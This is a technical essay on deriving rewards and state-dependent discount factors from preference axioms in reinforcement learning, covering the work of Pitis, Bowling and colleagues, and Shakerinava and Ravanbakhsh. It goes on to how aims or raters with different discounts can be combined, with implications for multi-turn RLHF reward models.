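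We can guarantee that the assumption holds by building new states out of histories. Pitis groups two histories together if they end in the same state and people would rank all possible continuations the same way after either one. Each group then becomes a state. In the apology task, this splits "second message" in two, just as the earlier fix did. But there may be uncountably many new states, even if the original environment has finitely many.

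The preferences are also hard to elicit. A system only chooses between prospects that begin in its present state, but the axioms require a ranking of lotteries over prospects that begin in different states. Pitis borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines a choice made before anyone knows the starting state. He argues that a designer who can set a system's internal memory faces a similar choice. This is a reasonable way to define the ranking, but it doesn't help anyone elicit it, and Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences over such abstract objects.

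### Deriving the reward and the discount

If the vNM axioms hold for lotteries over prospects, each prospect has a utility *U*(*s*, Π), where *s* is the starting state and Π is the policy. Pitis adds three axioms. Here *a*Π means "take action *a*, then follow Π", and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the distribution over next states.

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if Π and Ω produce identical behaviour from *s*, with the same probabilities, then (*s*, Π) and (*s*, Ω) are equally good.
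- Dynamic consistency: (*s*, *a*Π) is better than (*s*, *a*Ω) exactly when (*T*(*s*, *a*), Π) is better than (*T*(*s*, *a*), Ω).
- Horizon continuity: let Π*ₙ*Ω mean following Π for *n* steps and Ω afterwards. As *n* grows, *U*(*s*, Π*ₙ*Ω) approaches *U*(*s*, Π).

Irrelevance of unrealizable actions excludes preferences about what a policy would do in states it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude them too. Horizon continuity makes the future matter less the more distant it is, so that what happens in a finite time can affect preferences.

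The argument depends mostly on dynamic consistency, which requires the plan that looks better before an action to look better just after it. People often break this rule. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but takes the $100 once the hundredth day arrives. The axiom does not apply after the outcome of chance is known, so a plan may be better on average when the assistant sends a question and worse after one particular reply.

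The reward and the discount now follow in a few steps. Fix a state *s* and an action *a*, and consider every policy Π that could come next. There are two ways to score these continuations. One is *U*(*s*, *a*Π), the utility seen from before the action. The other is the average of *U*(*s*′, Π) over the next states *s*′, which is the utility seen from just after it. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank the continuations in the same way, including random mixtures of them. But two vNM utilities that agree on all lotteries can differ only in scale and shift. Call the shift *R*(*s*, *a*) and the scale Γ(*s*, *a*). Then

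*U*(*s*, *a*Π) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) E[*U*(*s*′, Π)],

where E stands for the average over next states. This is the usual recursion for the value of a policy, with Γ(*s*, *a*) in place of γ. Nobody put a reward or a discount into the axioms. The reward is the shift that an action makes to the utility of what follows, and the discount is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks the differences between futures. The scale has to be positive, but nothing in the derivation keeps it below 1.

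The cliff example shows how to find these numbers. One more step on the high path turns the plan worth 70 into one worth 60, and leaves "stay high forever" at 50. So 60 = *R* + 70Γ and 50 = *R* + 50Γ, which gives Γ = 0.5 and *R* = 25. One more step on the middle path turns the plan worth 80 into one worth 70, and leaves the plan worth 0 unchanged, so Γ = 0.875 and *R* = 0. In the supplement, Pitis completes the table with a discount of 0.9 for every other action and rewards of 10 for a step on the low path, −10 for jumping down to it and −2 for jumping from high to middle. These values reproduce all seven utilities.

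Letting the discount vary makes computation little harder. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, then some optimal policy depends only on the present state. An ordinary MDP, with its fixed discount, satisfies all seven axioms, but the cliff example shows that some preferences satisfying the axioms can't be represented with a fixed discount.

Choosing Γ by hand would still be difficult. Its size depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps, just as a monthly interest rate differs from an annual one. Small errors also matter, since raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady stream of rewards by more than 10%. Pitis suggests asking instead about the occupancies that Γ implies, because a policy's value changes in proportion to them.

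### A fixed discount that gets only the best policy right

A designer who wants to keep a standard MDP can partly do so. Let *U*\*(*s*) be the utility of behaving optimally from state *s*, and *U*\*(*s*, *a*) the utility of taking action *a* and behaving optimally afterwards. For any fixed γ below 1, set

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *U*\*(*s*, *a*) − γ E[*U*\*(*s*′)].

Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP". Its optimal policy is the truly optimal one, and it assigns that policy its true utility. It also assigns the true utility to one suboptimal action followed by optimal behaviour, because the formula computes the rewards from these utilities.

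The failed attempt to model the cliff example with γ = 0.9 was the optimizing MDP. It correctly assigns 70 to jumping down twice immediately and 60 to doing so one step later. After two wasted steps on the high path, it assigns 51 instead of the correct 55, and the error grows with each further one.

These errors can change the agent's decision. Suppose that during training the agent finds the jump from the high path to the middle but never the second jump. It can then either stay on the high path or drop to the middle and stay there. In the optimizing MDP, these plans have values of −30 and −20, so the agent drops. With the rewards and variable discounts in Pitis's supplement, the same plans have utilities of 50 and −2, so staying on the high path is better.

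If training reaches the optimum and people use only that policy, the misranking does no harm. Pitis proves that, with finitely many states, the error in a policy's value is a linear function of how far the policy falls short of the optimum in the MDP, so the error disappears at the optimum. But he stresses that the MDP can still reverse the order of imperfect policies. RLHF usually penalizes changing the model too much, so it does not aim for the reward's optimum. An auditor who compares two versions of a model is also nearly always comparing imperfect policies.

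The construction is also of limited use for designing rewards. The reward formula contains *U*\*, so the designer has to know the utility of the best behaviour in every state before training begins. If the transition probabilities change, *U*\* changes too, and the designer has to recalculate the rewards.

Every preference that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy also has an optimizing MDP, so a fixed-discount MDP can explain the optimal behaviour of someone whose preferences have no fixed discount. Anyone who infers rewards from that behaviour therefore cannot take a good fit as evidence that the discount is constant.

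### Starting from histories

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar formula without using prospects. They apply the vNM axioms to lotteries over finite histories, which record only what happened, not what a policy would have done elsewhere.

With only those four axioms, the history-dependent reward described earlier always works. Let *h* be a history, *t* a new step (an observation and the action taken in response), and *h*·*t* the history with that step added at the end. The reward is

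*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*).

In the apology task, let *u* be 1 if the history so far contains exactly one apology and 0 otherwise. An apology in the second message then earns 1 if the first message had no apology and −1 if it had one. The reward here depends on only one fact about the earlier messages, but in general it depends on the entire history.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write *t*·*A* for the lottery *A* with the step *t* put in front of every history. The axiom requires that, for every step *t* and all lotteries *A* and *B*,

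1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·*A*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) *B* ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·*B*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) *A*,

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(*t*) = 1. The person is then indifferent between two fair coin flips. One gives either *t* followed by *A*, or *B* alone, and the other gives either *t* followed by *B*, or *A* alone. Both carry an even chance of going through *t*, and the person does not mind which future *t* delays. For smaller values of γ(*t*), the axiom requires the difference in utility between *t*·*A* and *t*·*B* to be γ(*t*) times the difference between *A* and *B*.

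To get the Markov reward, let *A* be a single history *h* and *B* the empty history ε, choose the scale so that *u*(ε) = 0, and define *r*(*t*) as the utility of the step *t* on its own. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom, then multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*), gives

*u*(*t*·*h*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) + γ(*t*)*u*(ε)/(1 + γ(*t*)) = *u*(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)/(1 + γ(*t*))

*u*(*t*·*h*) + γ(*t*)*u*(ε) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

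*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for this formula. Bowling and colleagues call this result the Markov Reward Theorem.

The proof also suggests a way to measure the discount. By the formula, the utility of the same step twice in a row is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*r*(*t*), so γ(*t*) = *u*(*t*·*t*)/*u*(*t*) − 1 whenever *u*(*t*) is not zero. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts all single and doubled steps by preference, finds break-even gambles for them by repeated halving, and computes the rewards and discounts. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of distinct steps. This is fast enough for a small MDP, but in a language task every possible message could be a separate step. Unlike the linear-program test, the algorithm assumes that the preferences fit.

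The theorem covers only histories of finite length, so comparing policies that run forever takes an extra assumption. Bowling and colleagues treat one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, people weakly prefer the histories it produces. Abel and Ho point out that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. Pitis uses an assumption called horizon continuity for the same purpose.

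In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and so should ask whether the goal ought to obey them. For example, the designer can no longer treat two outcomes as incomparable.

### Forgetting the past when choosing the future

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, replace the fifth axiom with one that is easier to check. They too compare lotteries over finite trajectories. Their memorylessness axiom applies to any trajectory τ that ends in a state *s* and any two lotteries *L* and *M* that start there:

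τ·*L* ≽ τ·*M* exactly when *L* ≽ *M*.

In other words, the past has no influence on which future is better. From this and the vNM axioms they derive

*u*(*t*·τ) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(τ),

where τ is now any trajectory that can follow the step *t*, and *m*(*t*) is a positive number that they call a reward multiplier. The proof uses the same idea as Pitis's: a step in front leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so it can only rescale and shift the utilities. The designer has to supply two numbers per step instead of one per trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the resulting process an affine-reward MDP.

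They consider their approach simpler than Pitis's because it needs one axiom, while his needs two axioms and an assumption, and because finite trajectories are easier to handle than pairs of states and policies. Finite trajectories are also closer to what raters see. But using them turns Pitis's objection to trajectories into a restriction on the raters, who must judge the assistant's lucky guess by its outcome alone.

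Two stronger conditions lead to simpler rewards. Additivity requires that changing the earlier part of a trajectory not affect how later parts compare, even when these are only components of larger lotteries. Every multiplier must then be 1, so the utility is a sum of rewards. Such a sum can still reproduce the effect of a fixed discount γ if the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. Path-obliviousness goes further and requires people to care only about where a trajectory starts and ends. The utility is then a number for the final state minus a number for the initial state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and freestyle swimming as examples, whereas in gymnastics the manner of performance counts.

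None of these conditions guarantees that the preferences determine a single γ strictly between 0 and 1. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) obtains one by adapting the axiom of Bowling and colleagues to require that the same γ work for every comparison.

| Work | What people compare | Condition added to the vNM axioms | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
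| Pitis | Prospects | Markov preference and three axioms | Any positive number, depending on state and action, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number, depending on the step |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Additivity | 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Between 0 and 1, depending on the step |

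If "second message" is a single state, the apology task fails every condition in the table, because its first step reverses a preference between two futures. So the claim that a modified MDP can fit the vNM theorem holds only if preferences satisfy a further condition or the designer enlarges the state.

### Whether the factor may exceed 1

The table shows a disagreement about the discount's upper limit. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) had already proposed discounts that vary with the transition, for practical reasons. White wanted to describe a task separately from its environment's dynamics and to treat tasks that end and tasks that continue in the same way. For example, a discount of 0 on a transition marks the end of an episode. The discount never exceeds 1 in White's formalism, and Bowling and colleagues adopt the same range.

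Allowing discount factors above 1 makes it possible to represent the irritated traveller's preferences without adding a count of questions to the state. The traveller's utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0 for one, two and three questions. No discount factor up to 1 can reproduce them, but a factor of 4 can. If each question has a reward of −3.2 and the value of what follows is multiplied by 4, two questions are worth −3.2 + 4 × 1 = 0.8, and three are worth −3.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 0.

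But the same factor applies to every later question. The penalty for the tenth would be more than 65,000 times the penalty for the second, and nobody's irritation grows that much. If annoyance levels off after the third question, the past does affect how people compare futures, so memorylessness fails and the designer has to go back to counting questions. A factor above 1 is useful for modeling a short stretch of growing concern, but it is dangerous to extrapolate.

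Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(*t*) may be any non-negative number. But the equivalence holds only if γ(*t*) is positive, as their proof assumes. A factor of 0 would make all futures after *t* equally good, which breaks memorylessness unless people were already indifferent between them. Their framework therefore differs from memorylessness in allowing a factor of 0, which ends an episode, and in excluding factors above 1.

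The argument for capping the discount factor at 1 comes from two older works by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein, which Pitis discusses. They assume that every trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If an action has a factor above 1, repeating it forever gives a finite utility only if its reward is zero. Repeating that action before a trajectory with nonzero utility then multiplies the utility by the same factor each time, so the utility grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded.

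Pitis replies that some of these trajectories cannot occur, and that nobody needs preferences about them. His example is a game of chess in which a player makes the same pawn move forever. He also rejects the idea that each trajectory must have a utility of its own, because in his framework only prospects do. To illustrate, he changes the cliff so that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and raises the factor for that action to 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path as soon as it has slipped, its utility satisfies

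*U* = 25 + 1.2 (0.5*U* + 0.5 × 80),

which gives 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an unlimited total, but this has probability zero.

The point about impossible trajectories is sound, but it does not cover this example, because staying up for a thousand steps is unlikely but possible, and the weighted rewards along the way are enormous. The example works because the probabilities shrink faster than the rewards grow. The traveller example is similar. If a question fails 20% of the time, each further question multiplies the penalty by 4 and its probability by 0.2. The product is 0.8, so asking until the request is clear has a finite utility, also 0.8. If questions failed 25% of the time or more, the expected penalty would be infinite and horizon continuity would fail. Whether a factor of 4 is admissible thus depends on the environment, specifically on how clearly travellers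 write. Anyone who insists on bounded utility, or wants a preference that carries over to other environments, has a reason to keep the cap.

Capping the discount at every step is mathematically convenient but not necessary. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the discount depend on the state, the action and the next state. It obtains the standard results when all discounts stay below some number less than 1, then gives weaker conditions that are also enough. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) works with transition discounts that only have to be non-negative. Less was settled about learning algorithms when Pitis wrote. White's analysis covered convergence for discounts up to 1, and Pitis left the general case to future work.

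### Variable discounts in use

Economists have used variable discounts for years. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) lists models of saving, wealth and monetary policy that depend on them, including some in which the discount factor temporarily reaches or exceeds 1. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the discount as a state variable with its own equation. In many of these models the discount represents people's patience, but economists usually choose it so that the model matches data such as the distribution of wealth, rather than by asking people to compare prospects.

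Reinforcement learning researchers more often change the discount factor to make training work better. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to choose a discount factor γ between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. They distinguish a γ that is part of the task, because people want a discounted total, from a γ below 1 that is used only to estimate an undiscounted long-run total. Using a γ below 1 for this second purpose, as AdaGamma does, makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

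Many algorithms improve a value estimate by comparing it with the reward plus the discount γ times the estimate for the next state. If training can also change γ to make the two match, it can reduce the influence of the future by lowering γ, without learning anything about the task. When Wang and colleagues tested this, the learned discount was nearly the same in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. They instead propose choosing the discount so that a one-step estimate matches a return computed over several steps with a separate reference discount. The discounts learned this way had a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

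On a simulated humanoid, AdaGamma raised the average reward of a standard algorithm from about 5,371 to 6,908 over five runs. On a four-legged robot, it raised the average from about 3,101 to 4,130, but the runs varied so much that the ranges overlap. A fixed discount equal to the learned average did worse on both, so varying the discount between states seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also used the method to recommend coupons to about a million JD Logistics users for four weeks. Orders per user rose more than with the standard algorithm, at almost the same rate of subsidy. These results don't show that the learned discounts match anyone's preferences, because the method fits them to the system's own estimates of future reward.

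Variable discounts for language models also mostly serve the learning process. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) discounts each token (a word or piece of a word) by exp(−α*H*), where *H* is the model's uncertainty about that token, on a scale from 0 to 1. These discounts multiply, so text that follows an uncertain passage counts for less in training. People have no obvious reason to care less about the end of an answer because the model was uncertain at the beginning. *VETTA* (2026) uses one discount between turns of a conversation and another between tokens to work out which parts of a response deserve credit for the result.

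Some work from 2026 does start from preferences. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a discount that depends on state and action from the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency, much as Pitis does, but with an upper bound on the discount. It applies the independence axiom only to randomness from outside the agent, whereas Pitis also counts the agent's own random choices as lotteries. This narrower reading allows for the common practice of rewarding a system for keeping its behaviour varied. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) begins with preferences over whole histories, requires the decision maker to agree with their future self, and only then looks for a smaller state. Both papers are theoretical, so Lambert and colleagues' remark that people rarely modify the MDP in practice is right about modifications meant to represent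 preferences, though modifications meant to speed up learning are common.

The two motives are hard to separate, because a discount introduced to help training also changes what the system learns to do. *ProCredit* (2026) examines language models that work through a task over several turns. A discount below 1 penalizes an extra turn that changes nothing else, because that turn delays every later reward. In the experiments, discounting made the models use fewer turns on easy, medium and hard tasks, and accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

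Suppose, for example, that a model can finish a task in three turns with a 70% chance of success or in six turns with a 90% chance, and success earns a reward of 1 on the last turn. Without discounting, the longer attempt is better. At γ = 0.9 per turn, the shorter one is worth 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 and the longer one 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, so training favours the attempt that fails more often. If the model's users would gladly wait three more turns for a better answer, discounting has introduced a preference for the shorter attempt that they don't share.

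## Combining aims that discount the future differently

An assistant may serve some people who would gladly wait three more turns for a better answer and others who would not. Each group's preference may fit a Markov reward with a fixed discount. But Silviu Pitis showed in 2023, in the paper that Lambert and colleagues cite for the limits of the Markov form, that adding the two rewards generally fails to serve both groups. If the discounts differ, no Markov reward on the original states represents the combined preference, even with a discount factor that depends on the state and action. The same problem arises for one person with several aims.

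### The Procrastinator's Peril

In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a daily discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a daily discount factor of 0.9. The two aims count equally, so the value of a plan is the sum of its discounted play and discounted work.

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
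|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 | 3.20 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. Seen from today, a second day of play would add 0.25, but the work it replaces would add 0.27.

The next morning the agent faces the same choice. If it plans afresh with equal weights, one more day of play followed by work is again worth 3.20, against 3.00 for starting work now. It therefore postpones work every day and ends up with 1.00, the worst result in the table. A change in preferences cannot justify this result, because on every later day the agent also values playing forever at 1.00.

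Foresight may not help either. Suppose the agent knows that it will play on every later day whatever it does now. Working today would then give 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.80, while playing gives 1.00, so it plays.

This happens because the average of two fixed discounts is not a fixed discount. If a benefit is worth the same to both aims, its average weight is 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow, 0.53 the day after and 0.43 the day after that. The first day of delay multiplies the weight by 0.7, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81, and the factor keeps rising towards 0.9. The agent therefore becomes less patient about a given delay as that delay gets closer. A company whose shareholders have different discount rates has the same problem when it plans its dividends, as *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) points out.

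According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), when preferences shift with time like this, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another. Monday's agent wants to play only on Monday, but Tuesday's agent wants one more day of play. Both prefer endless work to endless play, so always putting off work fails by either standard.

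### Why no Markov reward fits

One might suspect that adding the two aims was the mistake. The usual defence of adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms and that the combined preferences do too. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which requires that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined preference is indifferent as well. Under these assumptions the combined utility must be a weighted sum,

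*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*,

with constant weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c*.

The proof starts by listing each person's utility for a lottery. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same combined utility, so *U* depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages their lists, and by the vNM theorem it also averages their values of *U*. Other proportions give weighted averages in the same way, and a function that preserves all these averages is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Making them positive requires the further assumption that the combined preference favours an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

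*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents the theorem as the traditional argument for aligning AI systems with people's combined preferences, then criticises that approach on practical, political and foundational grounds. The doubts about the vNM axioms apply here both to each person's preferences and to the group's.

Pitis applies the theorem to lotteries over prospects, with aims in place of people. Suppose aim *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, discount γᵢ and utility *V*ᵢ. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy Π, each aim obeys the usual recursion,

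*V*ᵢ(*s*, *a*Π) = *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + γᵢ E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′, Π)].

By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined utility is the weighted sum of these (the constant *c* changes nothing in the argument, so take it to be zero). If the combination also had a Markov reward *R* and a discount Γ, it would obey the generalised recursion that Pitis derived in 2019, which gives *R*(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) times the weighted sum of the E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′, Π)]. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

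*R*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(γᵢ − Γ(*s*, *a*)) E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′, Π)].

The left side does not involve Π, so the right side must be the same for every policy the agent might follow next. If those policies vary enough in how well they serve each aim, every bracket must be zero. Every aim with a non-zero weight must then have the same discount, Γ.

The procrastinator's three plans illustrate the clash. Their values for play and work are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0.5, 2.7). The first two plans give the same right side only if Γ is 1.1, and the right side is then −0.6. At that Γ the third plan gives −0.84, so no single Γ fits all three. A single discount could fit the first two plans alone, which is why the proof requires a sufficient variety of policies.

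The aims do not even have to disagree about rewards. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give an example with two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each pays $1 million once and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these discounted payoffs, in millions of dollars:

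| Years of waiting before they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait exactly two years. A policy that looks only at the present state cannot do this, since the hotel is in the same state in each year of waiting. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year yields 13.67, which beats both "now" and "never" but falls short of 14.11. (The paper attaches the 1/4 to waiting, but the total it reports matches expanding.)

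### Letting the weights change

Pitis keeps Harsanyi's weighted sum and the axiom of dynamic consistency from his 2019 paper. He gives up the assumption that the combined preference ignores the past. The repaired agent stores a current weight *y*ᵢ for each aim, which starts at *w*ᵢ. The designer also chooses a common discount γ. After every step, the agent updates each weight:

new *y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ × γᵢ / γ.

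The combined reward is the sum of *y*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all aims, where *y*ᵢ is the current weight of aim *i*. After *t* steps, this weight is *w*ᵢ(γᵢ/γ)*ᵗ*. Multiplying it by the common discount γ*ᵗ* gives *w*ᵢγᵢ*ᵗ*, which is the weight that aim *i*'s reward at step *t* should have when valued from the start.

With a common discount of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1. After one day of play, the weight on play drops to 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.556 × 0.5 + 2.70 = 2.98, while starting work immediately is worth 3.00. The agent therefore starts work, and it never stops because the weight on play keeps shrinking.

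This adds one number per aim to the state. The reward is Markov on the enlarged state, so Pitis's result, like the earlier failures, holds only for the original state. Fixed discounts require even less memory, because the number of steps so far determines all the weights. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is then enough to maximise the total, and that the best policy can be computed in polynomial time if no two discounts are extremely close together. In the long run this policy does what the most patient person wants, and the others' preferences break ties. Requiring a policy without memory loses value and also makes the computation harder, because deciding whether any such policy reaches a given total is NP-hard.

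*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies more general forms of discounting and reports that a time-consistent learning method does better than an earlier inconsistent one.

### What the designer still has to decide

The repair works for any common discount, and the designer's choice doesn't affect the agent's decisions. With a common discount of 0.5, one day of play would leave the weight on play at 1 and raise the weight on work to 1.8. The two options on the second day would then be worth 5.36 and 5.40, which are the earlier values times 1.8, so their order is unchanged. The highest of the individual discounts is the convenient choice because then no weight grows. With 0.5, the weight on work would pass 100,000 after twenty days.

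The common discount does matter for comparisons between situations that arise at different times, such as those Pitis imagines behind the veil of ignorance. Nothing the agent does could reveal which common discount is right, so Pitis treats the choice as normative. The starting weights are also a value judgement. If play had started with a weight below 0.6, the agent would never have played.

A more serious worry is that the preferences held in the first period determine the choices in all later ones. By the tenth day, the weight those preferences give to play is about 0.005, so someone who would like a day off then cannot take one.

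Economists had debated this before Pitis. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that when people have different time preferences, any Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities that gives no single person all the power must be time-inconsistent. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) had already reached the related result that such social preferences can be at once independent of the past, time-consistent and the same at every date only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

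In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency conflates two properties. Time consistency means that the best plan today is still the best tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date. A group with different discounts and fixed starting weights cannot have both properties, although one person with a fixed discount always does. Millner and Heal prove that the group is consistent exactly when each person's weight shrinks in proportion to that person's discount factor, which is the rule in Pitis's repair. It is time-invariant exactly when the weights stay constant, as they do for the procrastinator.

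Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which subjects chose on behalf of a group. Three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made one-off choices and never revisited a plan after part of it had happened. The objection is fair, because procrastination can be observed only when the time comes to act on a plan.

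Which property is preferable depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of hers. A time-invariant planner would look only at the future and take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again. Most people would find that unfair, so the plan made at the start should bind later decisions in this case. In another example, a nation finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. Time invariance is more plausible there as a description of what will happen, because earlier generations have no vote. Millner and Heal do not claim that it is the right ideal.

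A single conversation resembles the case of the twins. The traveller talking to the airline's assistant is the same person at the tenth turn as at the first, so it seems reasonable to hold the assistant to a plan that was good at the start. A service that runs for years while its users come and go is closer to the oil field, and the repair would permanently favour the preferences of its first users.

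### Discounting the preferences of the past

Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which gives up some consistency for fairness between generations. Earlier preferences still count, but less as they age. In one simple version, today's weights are an average of fresh equal weights and the weights that each earlier day would have implied for today under the repair, and a historical discount reduces the influence of older days.

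The table gives the weight on play when the weight on work is 1 and the common discount is 0.9. The historical discount of 0.9 is invented. The agent plays when the weight on play is above 0.6.

| Whose preferences count | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Value seen from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first day's | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 3.20 |
| Every day's so far, with a historical discount of 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 3.06 |
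| Only the present day's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With historical discounting, the agent plays for three days and then works. On the first day it intended to play only once, so it breaks its plan, but it still does better than if it had worked every day. This is not guaranteed, because with a historical discount of 0.6 or less, the weight on play never falls below 0.6 and the agent plays forever.

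Under historical discounting, the common discount no longer cancels, because the average combines weights carried over from earlier days with new ones. A common discount of 0.5 would make the agent start work on day 3 instead of day 4. A designer who chooses this method therefore has to justify two numbers that can't be derived from the preferences of the individual aims.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, use a similar method for a different purpose, discounting past payoffs where Pitis discounts past preferences. Their system shares out resources and keeps a running total of what each person has received, so that it can favour those who have had little. At each step, it multiplies the total by a factor below 1 and adds the new payoff. If payoffs are at most 1 and the factor is 0.9, the discounted total never exceeds 10,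 whereas an undiscounted total could reach 1,000 after 1,000 steps. In their experiments, a learning system found fair policies with discounted totals but failed with undiscounted ones as tasks grew longer. Discounting can also be fairer to people who were there from the start. If Bob joins ten steps after Alice, a system with undiscounted totals may give him nearly everything until he catches up, compensating him for steps when he was not present.

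### What follows for reward models

Suppose one rater cares mainly about whether the assistant's next message is pleasant, and another about whether the traveller eventually gets rebooked. With the procrastinator's numbers, a turn of small talk is worth 0.5 to the first rater, whose discount is 0.5, and a turn of progress is worth 0.3 to the second, whose discount is 0.9. A designer would normally add the two rewards and apply one discount to the sum. Small talk then earns more than progress at every turn, so the assistant makes small talk forever, whatever the discount. Raising the weight on progress far enough makes the assistant work on the rebooking at every turn, for a value of 3.00. No fixed weights make it uniquely optimal to send one pleasant message and then work.

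If raters compare possible continuations in the middle of a conversation, each rater discounts the future from that turn. Averaging their judgements with equal weights every time then reproduces the problem of the agent that plans afresh each morning. Comparing whole conversations from the first turn avoids this.

A reward model that takes the full transcript as input can count how many turns have passed, so it has the memory that the repair requires. But the designer may still lack the data, because the repair also requires a separate reward and discount for each rater or criterion. Pooled comparisons supply neither, particularly if nobody recorded who made them. With a few explicit criteria, the designer can train one scoring model per criterion, decide how steeply to discount each, and combine the scores using weights that change over time. With thousands of raters, the designer would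 probably have to group them by patience first.

Much of today's RLHF does not have this problem. If all the aims have the same discount, or none is discounted, a weighted sum of their Markov rewards is also Markov. If the reward model scores a complete response once and the episode ends there, there are no later rewards to discount differently, so fixed weights are enough. An auditor should therefore look for Pitis's problem in systems that collect rewards over many turns, where some criteria concern the next message and others the eventual result.

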